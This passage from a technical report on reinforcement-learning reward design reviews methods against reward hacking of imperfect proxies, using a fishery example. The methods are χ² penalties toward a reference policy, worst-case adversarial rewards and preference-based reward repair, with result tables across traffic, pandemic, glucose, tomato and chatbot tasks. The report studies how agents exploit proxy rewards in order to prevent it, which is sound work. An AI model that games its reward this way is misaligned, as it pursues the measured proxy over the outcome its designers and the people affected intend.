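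The reward the designer sees then still measures only the task. The smoothness term is usually also left out of the agent's estimate of future reward, so the agent has no reason to plan around it, for instance by harvesting little in good times to avoid ever having to make a large cut.

But the term can still weaken a response that should be strong. Under the 20% harvest, a survey error of 3 tonnes moves the catch by 0.6 tonnes, and a real 25-tonne fall in the stock cuts it by 5. If smoothing flattens the rule to 10%, both effects halve, to 0.3 and 2.5 tonnes. Averaging several surveys would reduce the effect of noise without dulling the response to the stock as much, though it adds some delay.

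### Staying close to a reference policy

The remedies described so far require the designer to know roughly what is wrong with the penalty. Three recent methods are meant for proxies with unknown faults. None was built for volatility penalties, but these are one kind of imperfect proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent on the proxy but penalise it for departing from a reference policy. They compare how often each policy visits a state and takes a given action there, counting later visits slightly less. If μ is this frequency for the new policy and μ_ref is the frequency for the reference, the departure is

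χ² = average of (μ/μ_ref − 1),

where the average is over the situations that the new policy visits. The agent then maximises

proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy there. A strongly correlated proxy therefore gets a lighter penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

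true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where each gain is the improvement over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward. For example, if r is 0.8, χ² is 0.36 and the proxy gain is 0.5, the true gain is at least 0.175. If χ² is 1, the bound is −0.125, so the true reward might fall. A designer who knows r can check whether the bound is above zero without ever measuring the true reward of the new policy.

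The usual method for chatbots compares only the actions two policies would take in the same state, so it can miss small differences that build up. In the glucose task, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a catch of 13 tonnes is close to a catch of 12, but it exceeds the example stock's maximum growth of 12.5 and eventually empties the fishery.

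Chatbot training also normally uses a different measure of departure, the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of μ/μ_ref. A situation that the new policy visits 1,000 times as often as the reference policy contributes about 7 to that average but 999 to the χ² average. The χ² penalty therefore rises much more sharply when the new policy does things the reference policy almost never does.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. In the chatbot task, a large reward model stands in for the true reward and a small one is the proxy.

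| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

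The χ² penalty prevented hacking in all five tasks. It also achieved about 84% of the possible improvement over the reference in traffic and 86% in glucose, taking training on the true reward as the ceiling. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%. (The tomato agent beat its supposed ceiling, so training on the true reward evidently didn't find the best policy there.)

These results overstate how well every penalised method works, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strengths by comparing the true reward each one achieved. A designer who could measure the true reward well enough to do this might not need a proxy.

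### Training against the worst plausible reward

The χ² method still trusts one proxy. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy. An imaginary adversary picks the one under which the current policy does worst, and the agent learns to do as well as possible against that choice. The adversary's best choice has an exact formula, which gives the guarantee

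true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

With the same figures as before (r of 0.8, χ² of 0.36 and a proxy gain of 0.5), the true gain is now at least 0.20 instead of 0.175. The bound is higher because the new formula subtracts the squared proxy gain from χ². The agent can't raise the proxy without departing somewhat from the reference, and the new formula doesn't count that necessary departure against the true gain.

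A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections, restrictions and smooth changes. The adversary can only change the weights, which rules out many absurd rewards and shows the designer where the policy is vulnerable. In the pandemic task, the adversary often gave smoothness a positive weight during training.

This version could help when a smoothness term has the wrong weight, but not much when a variable is missing, because no choice of weights can add the stock to a reward that includes only the catch. The pandemic results show this problem, as the agent trained with this version had a worst-case score of 0.65 when the adversary used the features in the proxy, but −0.17 when it could also use political cost, which the agent hadn't trained on.

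Liu and colleagues reran the χ² method for comparison. The references differ somewhat from those in the previous table, so scores can only be compared within each row.

| Task | Reference policy | χ² method | Worst-case training | Worst-case training with known features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | not tested |
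| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | not tested |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | not tested |

Worst-case training earned less true reward than the χ² method in traffic, tomato watering and the chatbot task, and more in the other two. It did much better than the χ² method under the adversary's rewards, scoring about −268 in traffic compared with −19,600. That comparison favours worst-case training because it was trained for those rewards, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward may reasonably accept a slightly lower score on it in exchange for the protection.

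The χ² method uses a second network to estimate how far the new policy departs from the reference. This network learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and the method was weak partly because the original version trained it too little to recognise rare situations. Training it more roughly halved the time that the traffic agent spent in situations the reference never visited.

Performance depends heavily on r. In the traffic task, values of 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy, but the other seven values tested did worse. In the pandemic task, every value from 0.1 to 0.6 did worse. Liu and colleagues chose the r with the best worst-case score, which doesn't require the true reward, but they admit that no principled method for choosing r exists yet.

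They suggest estimating r from a sample of situations in which someone has measured the true reward. If 100 independent measurements gave a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71. That interval would include 0.7, which beat the reference policy in the pandemic task, but also 0.5 and 0.6, which did worse.

### Repairing the reward from human feedback

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to correct the proxy itself. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, uses

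repaired reward = proxy reward + g,

where g is a correction that depends on the state, the action and the next state. It starts at zero. The method then repeats a cycle:

1. Train an agent on the current repaired reward.
2. Show people pairs of runs, one from the agent and one from a reference policy, and ask which is better.
3. Adjust g so that the repaired reward agrees with the answers.

The method assumes that a person prefers run A to run B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's total reward minus B's. If A's total is 2 points higher, the probability is about 88%.

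Many corrections could fit the same answers, so the training loss includes two further terms. These keep g near zero on pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, and on the preferred run of each pair that it ranked wrongly. The method therefore tends to lower the reward for the bad run instead of raising it for the good one, which suits a proxy that gives bad behaviour too much reward.

A volatility penalty often has the opposite fault, giving too little reward to a cut that the stock needs. The two extra terms fade over time, so g can eventually raise rewards as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with proxies that were too harsh. When a tomato-watering reward wrongly penalised three of the nine plant squares, the method still came close to the best result but needed more comparisons. In a traffic task, they removed the reward for speed, and one round of feedback repaired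 the proxy.

In the main tests, the repaired rewards produced agents that beat the reference policy in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. With nine training runs per method, the repaired rewards did statistically significantly better than each alternative at some stage in every task except traffic. No alternative was significantly better after the first round of feedback.

However, a program generated the answers, not people. It used the true reward and made some random errors. Performance in the tomato task fell when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise, so that an answer that had been right 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time. The method also failed to reach a near-optimal result in that task when it started from a random reward, so it needs a proxy that is at least partly informative.

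The length of the runs that people see also matters. Someone comparing only fifteen years of catches in the example fishery might prefer the constant quota, but anyone who could see that this quota had also left no fish in the water would presumably choose the other run.

### What if the reference policy is too steady?

All three methods use a reference policy, and the obvious choice is the policy managers followed before. If those managers kept the catch too steady, the χ² method would probably preserve that mistake.

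Suppose the right policy makes an emergency cut in 5% of years. If the old managers made one in 2% of years, and the policies differ only in how often they cut, √χ² is about 0.21. With r at 0.8, the proxy gain must then exceed about 0.13 standard deviations before the formula guarantees a true gain. If the old managers made cuts in only 0.1% of years, the required gain rises to about 0.93. If they never made cuts, χ² is infinite and the method rules out the right policy.

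The correlation test wouldn't reveal the problem either. Under a constant quota, a penalty on changes in the catch is zero every year. If the catch is the only other term, the proxy never varies, so it can't correlate with anything. If the reward also includes a changing fish price, the correlation is the same whether the penalty weight is 0.5 or 500.

Worst-case training has the same difficulty. Where the reference never acts, the correlation does not restrict the adversary, which can give an emergency cut an arbitrarily low score. The version with known features would limit this only if those features described the cut and its effects well.

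The pandemic results are consistent with this concern. The reference imitates lockdown policies that real governments used, and staying close to it missed most of the possible improvement. But nobody chose that reference for its steadiness, and no experiment in these papers varies how steady the reference is.

Reward repair depends less on a good reference policy because it uses the reference only for comparison. Even a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the usual one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference needs to cover enough different situations but doesn't need to perform well.

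Repair can still stop too early. Suppose the reference is a constant quota of 8 tonnes, and a heavy volatility penalty first leads the agent to a quota of 12, which collapses the stock. People prefer the quota of 8, so the method lowers the reward for 12. The agent then tries a quota of 10, which people prefer to 8. The proxy already ranks 10 above 8, so the method makes no further correction, although a catch that follows the stock might be better still. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar abstract example. A designer can reduce the risk by adding runs with deliberate cuts and recoveries to the comparisons.

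### Tests before deployment

A designer can look for distortion by training agents at several penalty weights, including zero, and plotting the true objective against the weight. Even if measuring the true objective during training is impractical, it may be feasible for a few finished agents. The fishery policies at the start of this report show why the penalised score isn't enough.

| Penalty weight | Policy with the highest penalised score | Penalised score | True objective |
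|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flexible | 20 | 16 |
| 1 | Damped | 16 | 17 |
| 2.9 | Damped | 12.2 | 17 |
| 3.1 | Constant | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | Constant | 12 | 12 |

When the penalty weight rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the penalised score hardly changes, but the true objective falls by 5. The safest choice is a weight well inside the range where the true objective is flat. Each weight needs several training runs, as with the flying robot.

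The best constant action is a useful baseline because it requires no learning. In the potato field, it is 2 potatoes at every step. If a trained agent does worse than this baseline on the true objective, comparing the penalised scores of the two shows whether to suspect the reward or the training.

Simulated shocks show whether the agent can still make a large change when it needs to. They should vary in size and frequency, because a penalty weight that works with rare shocks can make the agent overcautious with frequent ones, as it did in the potato field. If the reward includes an emergency exemption, the designer should also feed the agent readings that are too low and check whether its harvest becomes less steady.

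The test also has to last longer than the period the penalty covers. A penalty on yearly changes compares one year with the next, but under a quota of 12 tonnes, a small deviation in the stock shrinks by only about 10% a year. Shrinking by 90% takes about 22 years, or about 50 at a quota of 12.4 tonnes. A ten-year test is too short to show whether such a stock recovers.

If a long test isn't possible, the designer can at least count what remains at the end. In the example fishery, the constant quota leaves no fish after fifteen years, while the 20% harvest leaves almost 60 tonnes.
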